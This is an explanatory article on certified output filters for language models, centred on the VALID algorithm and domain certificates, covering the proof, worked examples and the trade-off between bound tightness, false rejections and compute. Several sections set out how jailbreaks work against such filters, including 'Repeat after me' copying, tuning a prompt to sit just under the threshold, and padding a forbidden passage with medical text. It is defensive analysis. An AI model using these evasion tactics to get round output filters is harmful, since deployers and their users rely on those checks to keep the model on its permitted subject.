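# Certified output filtering for language models: how tight the guarantee is, how many good answers it rejects, and what it costs to run

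## What is a certified output filter, and which three quantities pull against each other?

A certified output filter is a program that checks each answer a large language model proposes and either passes it on to the user or rejects it. Unlike other filters, it comes with a mathematical proof that, whatever the user types, the probability of a given unwanted answer getting through is at most a stated value.

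Such filters suit products with a narrow job. For example, a health service might build a chatbot for simple medical questions on top of a general-purpose model that can also explain tax law or write love poems, which the service doesn't want. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., ICLR 2025) introduced the guarantee under the name "domain certification". It modelled the guarantee on a copyright proposal in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which showed how to keep a model's output within a fixed number of bits of a "safe" model that had no access to the protected work.

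Emde and colleagues illustrate the risk with a hypothetical health chatbot that refuses to help a user commit tax fraud, but replies with a five-point plan when the user resends the request with a string of odd symbols at the end. A real case made the news in 2023, when a supermarket's meal planner produced toxic recipes after users entered toxic ingredients. Such failures can embarrass a deployer, who may also have a legal duty to validate the system and may not want to pay for people to use a medical chatbot as a free general assistant.

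### The probability of a whole answer

The guarantee is a statement about probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The students opened their", for example, "books" might have probability 0.35, "laptops" 0.22, "minds" 0.15 and "refrigerator" 0.0001 (Minneker, 2026, *N-gram Language Models*). The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer.

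The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$L(y|x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} l(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x)$$

Here $N$ is the answer's length in tokens, $y_n$ is the $n$-th token, and $y_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before it. Multiplying many token probabilities below 1 gives a very small number. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in ten billion.

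Real models behave much like this sum. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that, in models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the average log probability per token settles close to the model's average uncertainty about the next token and varies less as answers get longer. When this average is steady, the log probability of the whole answer falls linearly with length, so the probability falls exponentially. Emde and colleagues found the same roughly linear fall in log probability in their medical data.

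Training a model to be a helpful assistant weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that such training sharply concentrates probability, as measured by the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps at each point in the text. Even if the branching factor were only 1.5, a typical 100-token answer would have a probability of around $2 \times 10^{-18}$.

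So a tiny probability is normal for a good answer. A question about asthma has an enormous number of acceptable replies, each improbable, and the model produces one of them. A probability below one in a billion does not by itself mean that something has blocked an answer.

The prompt can also greatly change an output's probability. A 200-token tax-fraud plan would almost never follow a question about asthma. But if the user writes "Repeat after me:" and pastes in the whole plan, a model that copies each token with probability 0.999 will output the plan 82% of the time. People who write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) are searching for an $x$ that makes $L(y|x)$ large for some $y$ the deployer doesn't want. A safety claim that assumes ordinary prompts is therefore of very little use for judging the risk from jailbreaks.

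### Tested protection and proven protection

Deployers have two usual defences. They can train the model to refuse, typically by rewarding the kinds of reply that human raters prefer, or they can add a classifier such as Llama Guard, a separate model that sorts prompts or answers into safe and unsafe. Either may work well in practice, but the evidence for both comes from tests in which the developer runs a collection of attack prompts and counts how many succeed. The results cover only those prompts, and an attacker can study the defence and then write new prompts.

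In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) attacked 12 recent defences with methods adapted to each design, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of the 12 had originally reported attack success near zero. The attacks took considerable resources, more than a casual user would spend, but a successful prompt is easy to share, and Emde and colleagues point out that some adversarial suffixes work on a wide range of requests.

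Some developers say openly what their tests cover. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Because its experiments use fixed attacks, the paper describes them as testing the defence against an attacker who doesn't know it exists. It claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rewriting rule and optimises against it.

Tested filters also raise false alarms. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), adaptive attacks push the detection rate of existing detectors towards zero, while harmless prompts that look malicious increase the rate of false alarms. Certified filters raise many false alarms too.

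What a certificate does is replace "for the prompts we tried" with "for every prompt". Earlier certificates against hostile inputs to language models, as Emde and colleagues describe them, covered small changes around a given input, such as a few substituted tokens. Theirs covers all inputs. It can do so because their algorithm, VALID, compares the main model's probability for an answer with the probability from a reference model that never sees the prompt, so nothing the user types can raise the ceiling. (The papers call the reference model the "guide model".)

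If an ordinary classifier misjudges a tax-fraud plan and lets it pass, nothing limits how often a clever prompt can elicit that plan. A certified filter may also accept the plan sometimes, but its bound still limits how often the plan gets through.

A proof can be correct but useless. A certificate is vacuous if it only bounds the probability that a system returns an answer by 1 or more, because no probability exceeds 1 and so the bound rules nothing out. Emde and colleagues know of no better certificate for a general model without a filter.

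### Permitted, forbidden and harmless answers

A deployer must decide which answers the guarantee should keep out. Emde and colleagues divide all possible answers into three groups. The permitted subject contains what the system is meant to discuss, here medical questions and answers. The forbidden set $F$ contains answers outside that subject that the deployer wants protection against. The remaining answers are harmless, and the certificate does not cover them.

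The permitted subject is fairly easy to describe, but separating forbidden answers from harmless ones takes more judgement. They suggest asking whether an adversary would have any reason to want the answer, and whether it could hurt users, the deployer or third parties. "The sky is blue", repeated three times, has nothing to do with medicine, but nobody would attack a chatbot to get it and it hurts no one, so it can stay in the remainder. An easy recipe for tax fraud is something an adversary might want and could cause harm, so it belongs in $F$. A love poem is harder to classify. It is innocent enough, but users ask for poems often and each one takes computing time, so a deployer might forbid poems for that reason alone. They offer the two questions as a practical aid, and another deployer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

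Nobody can write out the full forbidden set, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. In practice a finite test set stands in for it. For their medical experiments, Emde and colleagues used SQuAD, a collection of general-knowledge questions and answers, with the medical categories removed. They also had to remove some answers by hand, because the forbidden set contains answers without their questions, and some of these could also answer a medical question. For example, "10 million people every year" might answer a geography question or describe how common a disease is.

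The choice of test set matters because a certificate for answers to geography questions doesn't cover tax-fraud plans. A health service concerned about tax fraud would need to put tax-fraud plans in its own test set and compute the bound for those.

### Atomic certificates, domain certificates and false rejections

Write $M(y|x)$ for the probability that the filtered system returns answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An atomic certificate is an upper bound on this probability for one particular answer, over all prompts:

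$$M(y|x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

For example, if the exact text of a tax-fraud plan has an atomic certificate of $10^{-12}$, the system returns that text with a probability of at most one in a trillion for any prompt.

Emde and colleagues want the upper bound to be small for forbidden answers and large for permitted ones, since a very small bound on a sound answer about asthma would stop patients from getting it.

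A domain certificate $\varepsilon$ is the largest atomic certificate of any answer in the forbidden set, or in the test set that represents it. If the set held three tax-fraud plans with atomic certificates of $10^{-12}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-9}$, the domain certificate would be $10^{-9}$, however small the other two were.

Emde and colleagues recommend a bound of $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a deployer who handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response from the test set per year. Ten requests per second come to about 315 million a year, so any one forbidden answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. This bound is too generous for a whole set of forbidden answers, because a domain certificate limits the probability of each answer separately and the risks add up. If a thousand forbidden answers were all at the limit, the certificate alone would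 permit about 300 appearances a year.

The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate answers that the filter rejects. If it rejects 10 of 100 good answers about asthma, the rate is 10%. Developers measure this rate on a sample of permitted answers, whereas the certificates are proven. The measured rate applies to real users only as far as their questions resemble the sample.

### What pulls against what

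A certified output filter has to trade off the tightness of its certificate, its false rejection rate and the compute it needs. Any one of these is easy to get right alone. A filter that rejects everything needs little compute and has a perfect certificate for every forbidden answer, but it is useless to patients. Accepting everything also takes little compute and avoids all false rejections, but it leaves the filter with no useful certificate. It is hard to get a tight bound on the tax-fraud plan while letting most of the asthma answers through and staying within the deployer's compute budget.

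Three settings move the balance:

- The **reference model** gives each answer a probability $G(y)$ without seeing the prompt. Emde and colleagues train it only on the permitted subject, so that a tax-fraud plan scores very low. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, start from a ready-made general model and adapt it.
- The **threshold** $k$ is the largest log ratio of $L(y|x)$ to $G(y)$, per token, at which the filter accepts an answer. Lowering it makes the filter stricter.
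- The **draw limit** $T$ is the number of answers the system may sample before it gives up and abstains. With $T = 1$, a single rejection ends the matter.

| Change | Certificate | False rejections | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Tighter | More | Higher when the system may redraw, since it rejects more often |
| Higher draw limit | Looser, in proportion to the limit | Fewer | Up to one full answer per permitted draw |
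| Reference model that separates permitted from forbidden answers better | Tighter at the same false rejection rate | Fewer at the same tightness | May need a larger model or more training |

The draw limit puts computing cost in direct conflict with the other two quantities. If the filter rejects the first answer to a patient's question, the model can get a second or a fifth attempt, which reduces false rejections. But an attacker gets the same number of attempts, so the upper bound on the probability of a forbidden answer rises with the limit, and the deployer pays for the extra text. Even with one draw, somebody has to train the reference model and run it on every proposed answer.

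Emde and colleagues expect a deployer to choose the guarantee first. The health service would decide how small $\varepsilon$ must be for the answers it wants to prevent, choose a threshold and a draw limit that achieve that bound, and only then find out how many of its good medical answers the filter accepts.

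## How does comparing two models produce a guarantee?

VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal) limits how much more probable an answer may be under the main model than under a reference model that is not given the prompt. It is a form of rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique in which one model generates samples and a fixed rule determines which to keep.

### The algorithm

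For each prompt $x$, the system works as follows:

1. The main model draws a complete answer $y$, which has $N$ tokens, with probability $L(y|x)$.
2. The reference model reads the answer without the prompt and computes $G(y)$.
3. The filter compares the two. If $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, the system returns $y$ and stops.
4. Otherwise the system discards $y$ and draws again, up to $T$ draws in total.
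5. If the filter rejects all $T$ draws, the system abstains.

Each increase of 1 in $k$ doubles the allowed average per-token ratio of the main model's probability to the reference model's. With $k = 2$, the main model's probability may be up to 4 times the reference model's per token, on average.

A good answer about asthma is fairly probable under both models, so the ratio is modest. It's usually above 1 because only the main model is given the question, so the threshold must be high enough to accept such answers. After a successful jailbreak, the main model may readily generate a tax-fraud plan, but the reference model still gives the plan a tiny probability, so the ratio is very large and the filter rejects it.

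Emde and colleagues call the combined system a "meta-model" because it also takes a prompt $x$ and returns an answer $y$ with some probability, $M(y|x)$. The guarantee applies to $M$, while the main model inside it remains as easy to jailbreak as before.

### Why the allowance grows with length

The filter multiplies $k$ by the answer's length because the ratio between the two models' probabilities compounds with each token. In an invented example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the reference model gives each token 0.05 in permitted text and 0.01 in forbidden text. The main model's probability is therefore 2 times the reference model's for each token in permitted text and 10 times for each token in forbidden text.

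Over ten tokens, the ratio for the permitted answer is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A forbidden answer of three tokens has a ratio of $10^3 = 1{,}000$. Any single limit on the total ratio would therefore reject the long permitted answer or accept the short forbidden one. The log ratios per token are 1 and about 3.32 at every length, so any $k$ between those values separates the two kinds of text. Real answers are less regular, but the log ratios in the medical experiments also grew with length.

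### The proof

The theorem states that, for every answer $y$ and every prompt $x$,

$$M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The proof is short. Fix one answer $y$ and suppose first that the system may draw only once. For any given prompt, the filter either rejects $y$ or accepts it. If it rejects $y$, then $M(y|x) = 0$, and the inequality holds because its right-hand side can't be negative. If it accepts $y$, the system returns $y$ exactly as often as the main model draws it, so $M(y|x) = L(y|x)$. But the filter accepts $y$ only when $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, which is the same as

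$$L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$$

So $M(y|x)$ is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ in both cases.

The system can make up to $T$ draws. To return $y$ on a particular draw, it must reject every earlier draw, then draw $y$ and accept it. The probability of reaching that draw is at most 1, so each draw adds at most $2^{kN} G(y)$ to the probability of returning $y$. Over $T$ draws, the total is at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$, which gives the theorem.

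The prompt $x$ appears only on the left side of the inequality. The right side depends on the length of the answer, two settings that the deployer chose, and $G(y)$, the score from a reference model that doesn't take the prompt as input. A jailbreak can change $L(y|x)$ by any amount, which may switch the filter's decision from "accept" to "reject", but it can't change the bound. If the reference model did take the prompt as input, $G(y)$ would become $G(y|x)$, and a jailbreak that raised it would also raise the bound.

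The bound holds even if the reference model is badly trained, but it is then too large to be useful. Emde and colleagues start from a hypothetical ideal model that gives high probability to permitted text and zero to everything forbidden. With that model as the reference, the bound on every forbidden answer would be zero. A real reference model gives forbidden answers small positive probabilities, and how small they are can be measured only by experiment.

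The proof requires the filter to score answers with the same probabilities that the system uses to draw them. Many chatbots run at a low "temperature", a setting that makes probable tokens even more probable. In the extreme case, the system always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer to the same prompt with probability 1. If the filter used the model's unadjusted probabilities, it might score that answer at $10^{-10}$ and accept it, and the stated bound would be false. Emde and colleagues drew their medical answers at temperature 1 without excluding improbable tokens, so this problem did not arise there.

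They also derive the exact probability that the system returns an answer. Let $\phi$ be the probability that the filter rejects a single draw for prompt $x$. If the filter accepts $y$, then

$$M(y|x) = L(y|x) \cdot \frac{1 - \phi^T}{1 - \phi}$$

and otherwise $M(y|x) = 0$. (The published statement gives the limit for acceptance as $kG(y)$, which must be a slip, because its proof uses $2^{kN}G(y)$.) If the filter rejects half of all draws and the system may draw five times, the fraction comes to about 1.94, which is also the average number of draws. The theorem allows for a factor of 5. An attacker could come close to that only with a prompt for which the filter rejects nearly everything the model writes.

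### A worked example

Emde and colleagues give only token probabilities in their illustration. With an answer of 10 tokens, a threshold of $k = 2$ and a single draw, the theorem gives actual certificates:

| | Permitted answer | Forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reference model, per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Main model, whole answer | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-10}$ |
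| Reference model, whole answer | about $10^{-13}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| Log ratio per token | 1 | 3.32 |
| Decision at $k = 2$ | Accept | Reject |
| Certified bound | $0.2^{10} \approx 10^{-7}$ | $0.04^{10} \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Each bound is the reference model's probability per token multiplied by $2^k = 4$, with the product raised to the power of the length in tokens.

On its own, the main model gives both answers the same probability, $10^{-10}$. The certified bound for the forbidden answer is $1.05 \times 10^{-14}$, about 9,500 times smaller. This ratio understates the benefit of the certificate, because the bound holds for all prompts, while another prompt might raise the main model's probability of giving the forbidden answer close to 1.

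For the permitted answer, the bound is about a thousand times larger than the probability the main model gives it, so the filter accepts the answer. If a prompt raised the main model's average probability above 0.2 per token, to 0.3 for example, the filter would reject this good answer. The filter cannot distinguish a model that is confident because the question was easy from one that is confident because of a prompt such as "Repeat after me".

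Length matters a great deal to the size of the bound. If $\bar{g}$ is the reference model's average probability per token (the geometric mean), the theorem becomes

$$M(y|x) \le T \cdot (2^k \bar{g})^N$$

For the forbidden text above, $2^k \bar{g}$ is 0.04. The bound would be 4% for a one-token answer, which is weak, and about $10^{-140}$ for a 100-token answer. If $\bar{g}$ is above $2^{-k}$, which is 0.25 here, the bound exceeds 1 from the first token and grows with length, so it guarantees nothing. A certificate is therefore strongest for long answers whose tokens consistently have low probability under the reference model.

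### What an attacker can still do

With the filter in place, the prompt that makes a forbidden answer most probable is usually useless to an attacker.

Emde and colleagues explain this with the answer "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts. The main model is very likely to give this answer when instructed to repeat the sentence, moderately likely when asked "What does a cow drink?", and less likely when asked "Which animal drinks milk?" The reference model's score for the answer is the same in all three cases. So if the filter rejects the answer after the second prompt, it must also reject it after the instruction to repeat, where the main model's probability is higher. Only the third prompt can then get the answer through, and only if the main model was unlikely to give it.

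They state the attacker's problem formally. With a single draw, the best prompt is the one that solves

$$\max_x \; L(y|x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(y|x) \le 2^{kN} G(y)$$

The attacker has to make the forbidden answer as likely as possible without exceeding the limit above which the filter rejects it. In the worked example, the ordinary prompt already exceeds that limit, with 0.1 per token against 0.04. A jailbreak that raised this to 0.9 per token would give the main model a 35% chance of writing the answer, but the filter would always reject it. The attacker's best option would be to lower the probability to exactly 0.04 per token, at which the system would return the answer once in about 95 trillion attempts, or about once every 300,000 years at 10 requests per second. The attacker could also switch to another wording of the same content, which would have its own bound.

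Emde and colleagues add that an attacker may find it hard to identify the best prompt in practice, because the limit applies to the whole answer and does not split into a target for each token. The attacker also needs to estimate the ratio between the two models, but Emde and colleagues expect the reference model to be a custom one whose weights the attacker can't inspect. The attacker would see only whether the system returned an answer.

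This is a reasonable argument about difficulty, but it is weaker than the theorem and depends on the deployer keeping the reference model private. Emde and colleagues have published the two medical reference models from their experiments, one trained on the dataset's answers and the other trained further on answers from Llama-3-8B. If a deployer used one of these unchanged, an attacker could download it and compute $G(y)$ exactly. That would make the bound easier to reach but would not raise it, because the certificate doesn't rely on secrecy.

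### The constriction ratio

Emde and colleagues measure how much the filter improves on the unfiltered model with the constriction ratio. They define it as the smallest provable bound for the main model divided by the smallest provable bound for the filtered system. Since the only known bound for the main model is the vacuous value of 1, they use its probability for the answer after an ordinary prompt from the dataset instead:

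$$\text{CR} = \frac{L(y|x)}{2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)}$$

This version of the ratio understates how much the certificate improves on the main model's worst case, because an attacker's prompt could make the numerator much larger. In the worked example, the ratio is about 9,500 for the forbidden answer and about 1/1,000 for the permitted one.

A large ratio on forbidden answers looks like a second piece of good news, alongside the fact that the filter rejects them. With a single draw, however, it is the same news. Set $T = 1$ and take logarithms:

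$$\log_2 \text{CR} = \log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} - kN$$

The right-hand side is the quantity the filter checks minus the limit for that quantity. It is positive, and the constriction ratio therefore exceeds 1, exactly when the filter rejects the answer. For a rejected answer, the size of the ratio measures how far the quantity exceeded the limit. Emde and colleagues do not state this, but it follows directly from their definitions.

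With the threshold set so that the filter rejected 10% of the good medical answers, 99% of the forbidden answers in the test set had a constriction ratio above $10^{6.3}$, with a median of about $10^{24}$. These figures show that the filter rejected at least 99% of the forbidden answers, most of them by a huge margin. The filtered system would never return those rejected answers for the prompts used in the test, although the paper describes them as less likely by a factor equal to the constriction ratio. This is a strong result, but a deployer should not count it twice, as both a rejection rate and a constriction ratio.

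The identity also shows that the filter can accept off-topic answers. In another experiment, Llama-3-8B wrote the off-topic answers itself. In Emde and colleagues' results for their largest reference model, with the filter again rejecting 10% of good answers, a tenth of the off-topic answers had a constriction ratio of about $10^{-8}$ or less. These ratios are below 1, so the filter must have accepted at least a tenth of the off-topic answers. The theorem still limits how often the system can return each of them, but the filter made no difference to them for the prompts in the experiment.

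With $T > 1$ draws, the match is slightly looser, because the ratio exceeds 1 only if the answer misses the cut by more than $\log_2 T$ bits over the whole answer. For five draws, this is about 2.3 bits, which is negligible next to margins of 24 orders of magnitude.

The constriction ratio doesn't show how low the bound is. If a model gives a forbidden answer a probability of 0.5 on some prompt and the certificate limits it to 0.05, the ratio is 10, which is good, but the system might still return that answer once in 20 requests.

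### Any score that ignores the prompt will do

The theorem describes $G$ as a language model, whose probabilities over all possible answers add up to 1. The proof never uses this fact. It needs a number for each answer that isn't negative and doesn't depend on the prompt. Write $b(y)$ for any such number, and let the filter accept $y$ only when

$$L(y|x) \le b(y)$$

The same two cases as before give $M(y|x) \le T \cdot b(y)$. VALID is the special case in which $b(y) = 2^{kN} G(y)$. Doubling every score from the reference model would make the scores sum to 2, so they would no longer be probabilities. The filter would accept more answers and every bound would double, but the theorem would still hold.

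Even a list of banned answers is a crude certified output filter. It sets $b(y)$ to 0 for every answer on the list and to 1 for every other answer, so its certificate is perfect for the listed answers and vacuous for the rest. A reference model is useful because it can give a small score to a forbidden answer that nobody thought to list. The model's probabilities need to add up to 1 when a deployer wants to sum the bounds for many answers, but not for the bound on any single answer.

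Emde and colleagues suggest replacing $kN$ with a more flexible function of the answer's length, learned from data. They note that this function could still provide certificates, and it can, because the prompt can't change the length of a fixed answer.

They also mention a rule that accepts some answers at random, similar to one in the copyright paper by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, and say it would give identical bounds. One version would accept $y$ with probability $b(y)/L(y|x)$ when $L(y|x)$ is above $b(y)$, and always accept it otherwise. With one draw, the system would then return $y$ with probability equal to the smaller of $L(y|x)$ and $b(y)$. Good answers for which $L(y|x)$ is above $b(y)$ would sometimes be accepted instead of always being rejected. An attacker would also benefit, because any prompt that pushed $L(y|x)$ above $b(y)$ for a forbidden answer would make the system return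 it with probability exactly $b(y)$, so the attacker wouldn't need to tune the prompt precisely.

### Which logarithm the reported thresholds use

The theorem contains $2^{kN}$, so the logarithm in the algorithm must be base 2. But the paper specifies no base, either for the "log" in the algorithm or for the thresholds in its experiments, such as the $k = 5.35$ that best separated medical answers from the rest. Emde and colleagues do not give the base in the notes to their published reference models either. This matters in practice because standard machine-learning software returns natural logarithms by default.

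A threshold of 5.35 lets the main model's probability exceed the reference model's by a factor of about 41 per token if the logarithm is base 2, or about 211 if it is natural. Over a 10-token answer, the resulting bounds differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

If the experiments used natural logarithms throughout, and $e^{kN}$ in place of $2^{kN}$ when computing the bounds, then the reported certificates are correct and only the units of $k$ differ from the theorem's. If they used natural logarithms in the filter but $2^{kN}$ in the bound, the reported certificates would be too small. Nothing published suggests that this happened, and anyone who reruns the experiments can check using the constriction ratio. With one draw, the median ratio on forbidden answers should pass 1 at the threshold where the filter rejects exactly half of them. Until the base is known, a deployer should not copy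 5.35 into a new system and compute the certificate from the theorem.

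## What does a certificate of one in ten billion rule out?

When Emde and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter rejected 10% of good answers, 95% of the forbidden answers in their test sets had an atomic certificate below $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. This held for all three of their settings, which were medical questions, Shakespeare's plays and news about computer science. Each certificate limits how often the system returns one exact text, and the same content in slightly different words has its own certificate. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker has only a one in ten billion chance of getting such a chatbot off its subject.

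### One wording and any wording

Suppose a jailbreak makes an unfiltered model write a tax-fraud plan every time. Each plan is 100 tokens long, and at every step the model picks one of two equally likely tokens. Each token halves the probability of the text, which is what "1 bit per token" means. The model can write $2^{100}$ plans, each with a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Even without a filter, each individual plan is far less likely than one in ten billion, but the user still gets a plan every time.

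To rule this out, a deployer would need an event bound, which is an upper bound on the probability that the system returns any forbidden answer, however it is worded. An event bound is easy to confuse with a bound on each answer separately. Emde and colleagues' project page describes a domain certificate in plain language as a bound on the probability that a model produces an output outside its domain, which reads like an event bound. But the formal definition beside it bounds each answer separately, and the proof supports only that definition. Zhang and colleagues call the domain certificate a "global safety guarantee" but also define it answer by answer.

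An atomic certificate protects one chosen text against every prompt. The figure of $2^{-100}$ holds only for the jailbreak in the example. Someone else could paste one of the plans after "Repeat after me:", and the unfiltered model would copy it most of the time. If that plan has a certificate of $10^{-10}$, no prompt can make the filtered system output it with a probability above $10^{-10}$. An attacker who sent ten requests per second would wait at least 30 years, on average, for the exact text to appear.

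A bound on an exact string is more useful when the exact words matter. A leaked password is useless with one character changed, so the bound gives its owner most of the protection they need. A tax-fraud plan works just as well in another wording, so bounding one version of it gives much less protection.

The filter may still reject every wording of the plan, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The medical experiments use a threshold of $k = 5.35$, which in base 2 allows the main model's average probability per token to be about 41 times the reference model's. If the reference model gives tax-fraud plans an average of 0.01 per token, the main model's limit is about 0.41. The jailbroken model above gives each plan 0.5 per token, so the filter rejects them all. But if the attacker asks for more unusual phrasing and the main model's average for each plan falls to 0.4, the filter accepts every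 plan. Each plan then has a certificate of about $10^{-39}$, yet the user again gets one every time. These probabilities are invented, but they are consistent with the theorem.

In the medical tests at this threshold, the filter rejected 99% of the forbidden answers and only 1% of the good ones, so it seems to keep out ordinary off-topic content quite well. But developers have the same kind of evidence for uncertified classifiers, and an attacker can look for the forbidden answers that the filter accepts.

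### Adding up the bounds

In principle, an event bound follows from the atomic certificates, because the probability of returning any forbidden answer is the sum of the probabilities of returning each one. Let $F_N$ be the forbidden answers that are $N$ tokens long, and let $G(F_N)$ be the probability that the reference model, writing freely, would produce one of them. Summing the theorem over $F_N$ gives, for every prompt $x$,

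$$\Pr(M \text{ returns an answer in } F_N \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(F_N)$$

At $k = 5.35$ and $N = 30$, the multiplier $2^{kN}$ is $2^{160.5}$, or about $2 \times 10^{48}$. With one draw, the bound is below 1 only if $G(F_N)$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-49}$. Even if the reference model produced a forbidden answer only once in a trillion answers, the bound would be around $10^{36}$, so in practice the event bound is vacuous. If the published threshold uses natural logarithms, the multiplier is about $5 \times 10^{69}$.

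Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum exists but call it intractable, because nobody can list the forbidden set or describe it precisely. Instead, they look at the worst single answer, which they can estimate better from a finite sample.

Both difficulties are real, but the multiplier is the bigger obstacle. Even with a perfect description of the forbidden set and the exact value of $G(F_N)$, the event bound at this threshold would be useless. A deployer could also estimate how often the reference model writes forbidden answers without listing them all, by having it write three million answers and counting the forbidden ones. If there were none, the deployer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Judging that many answers would almost certainly require another classifier, which would make mistakes of its own, but the calculation is feasible.

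### A fixed allowance for the whole answer

The multiplier gets so large because the filter allows another $k$ bits for every token. The alternative is a fixed allowance of $K$ bits for the entire answer, however long it is. The filter would accept $y$ only when

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le K$$

The same proof as before then gives $M(y|x) \le T \cdot 2^K \cdot G(y)$. The multiplier no longer depends on length, so the sum over the whole forbidden set is simply

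$$\Pr(M \text{ returns an answer in } F \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^K \cdot G(F)$$

Vyas and colleagues prove a bound of this form in their copyright work, for a reference model that does see the prompt. They need it because a close imitation can infringe copyright just as an exact copy can. Their proof applies to any set of outputs, including the set of all outputs substantially similar to a protected work.

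The difficulty is that $K$ has to be small. Suppose the reference model writes a forbidden answer once in a million times, so $G(F) = 10^{-6}$, and the deployer wants the system to return one in at most one of every thousand requests. With a single draw, $2^K$ can be at most 1,000, so $K$ can be at most about 10 bits. For a 30-token answer, that is about a third of a bit per token, compared with 5.35 bits under the length-scaled rule. If the system may draw five times, the limit on $K$ falls to about 7.6 bits. Once in a thousand is also a lenient target, since at ten requests per second it would permit about 315,000 forbidden answers a year.

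A filter this strict would reject most useful answers. In the illustration from Emde and colleagues, permitted text has a log ratio of 1 bit per token, so a filter with a 10-bit allowance rejects every answer longer than ten tokens.

There is also a limit that doesn't depend on invented token probabilities, because the event bound applies to good answers as well as forbidden ones. Suppose patients ask $n$ questions that all need different answers, and the system gives a right answer to each, in any wording, at least 90% of the time. By the event bound, the right answers to each question must have a total probability of at least $0.9 / (T \cdot 2^K)$ under the reference model. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1 across all the questions, so

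$$n \le \frac{T \cdot 2^K}{0.9}$$

With $K = 10$ and one draw, $n$ is at most about 1,100, so the chatbot can reliably give only about that many different answers. That makes it little more useful than a list of frequently asked questions. To give a million different answers, it would need about 20 bits, and the reference model would have to write forbidden answers only about once in a billion times to meet the same target. This limit is inferred from the bound and is not a published result. It exists because the reference model isn't given the question and has to spread its probability over the answers to all questions.

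Scaling the threshold with length therefore lets the filter accept good answers, but the deployer can no longer promise the event bound. This is probably the right choice for a chatbot with answers of ordinary length, because a filter that rejects nearly everything doesn't protect anyone.

Length scaling also lets an attacker hide a forbidden passage in permitted text. In the earlier illustration, the log ratio is 1 bit per token for medical text and 3.32 bits for forbidden text, and the threshold is $k = 2$. A forbidden passage of ten tokens has a total log ratio of 33.2 bits against an allowance of 20, so the filter rejects it. If the main model first writes 14 tokens of medical text, the total is 47.2 bits against an allowance of 48, and the filter accepts the whole answer. The certificate for the complete text still holds, at about $10^{-24}$, but the forbidden passage reaches the user.

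Under a fixed allowance, the padding would only hurt the attacker, because the medical tokens would add to the log ratio without raising the limit. This is arithmetic from the acceptance rule. A real reference model might give a sudden change of subject a very low probability, and the attacker would then need more padding.

### Ten requests a second for a year

The difference between one text and many also matters for the deployment example, in which Emde and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon \approx 10^{-9}$ for a deployer who can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That value fits a test set of one or a few answers. The table shows the largest expected number of appearances per year, at ten requests per second, under several readings of the guarantee.

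| What the deployer wants to keep out | Certificate for each text | Most appearances expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| One listed text | $10^{-9}$ | 0.3 |
| Any of 1,000 listed texts | $10^{-9}$ | 315 |
| One plan in about a million wordings | $10^{-9}$ | 330,000 |
| One listed text, with a looser certificate | $10^{-5}$ | 3,150 |

A million wordings is not many, since a plan with 20 places where either of two words would do has $2^{20}$ versions, or slightly over a million. To limit the 1,000 listed texts to one appearance a year combined, each would need a certificate of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$.

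The last row uses the domain certificate of $10^{-5}$ that Emde and colleagues report in their experiments on medical questions when the filter rejects 15% of good answers. This certificate is much looser than most of the atomic certificates because the worst answer sets it. Under this guarantee, the system could return the worst listed answer about nine times a day.

All these numbers are upper bounds. They assume that all 315 million requests come from an attacker who has found the best possible prompt, while most users of a health chatbot are asking about their health. The figure of 315 also assumes that all 1,000 texts are exactly at the limit. A deployer can get a tighter bound by adding up the actual atomic certificates. If one text has a certificate of $10^{-9}$ and the other 999 have $10^{-12}$, the total is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the expected number of appearances is at most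 about 0.6 a year. This sum is intractable for the full forbidden set but easy to compute for a finite list, and it is more useful than the maximum for the question in the deployment example.

### Every prompt, but a sample of answers

The theorem holds for every prompt and every answer, but a deployer can't know how large the bound is for forbidden answers that nobody has scored. On their project page, Emde and colleagues therefore claim the certificate of $10^{-10}$ only for a finite set of responses.

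A finite random sample does support a statistical claim about the other answers from the same source. Suppose a deployer draws 1,000 forbidden answers at random from some source and finds that all of them have bounds of at most $\varepsilon$. If more than 0.3% of the answers from that source had bounds above $\varepsilon$, the chance of drawing none of them would be less than 5%. The deployer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the answers from that source have bounds above $\varepsilon$.

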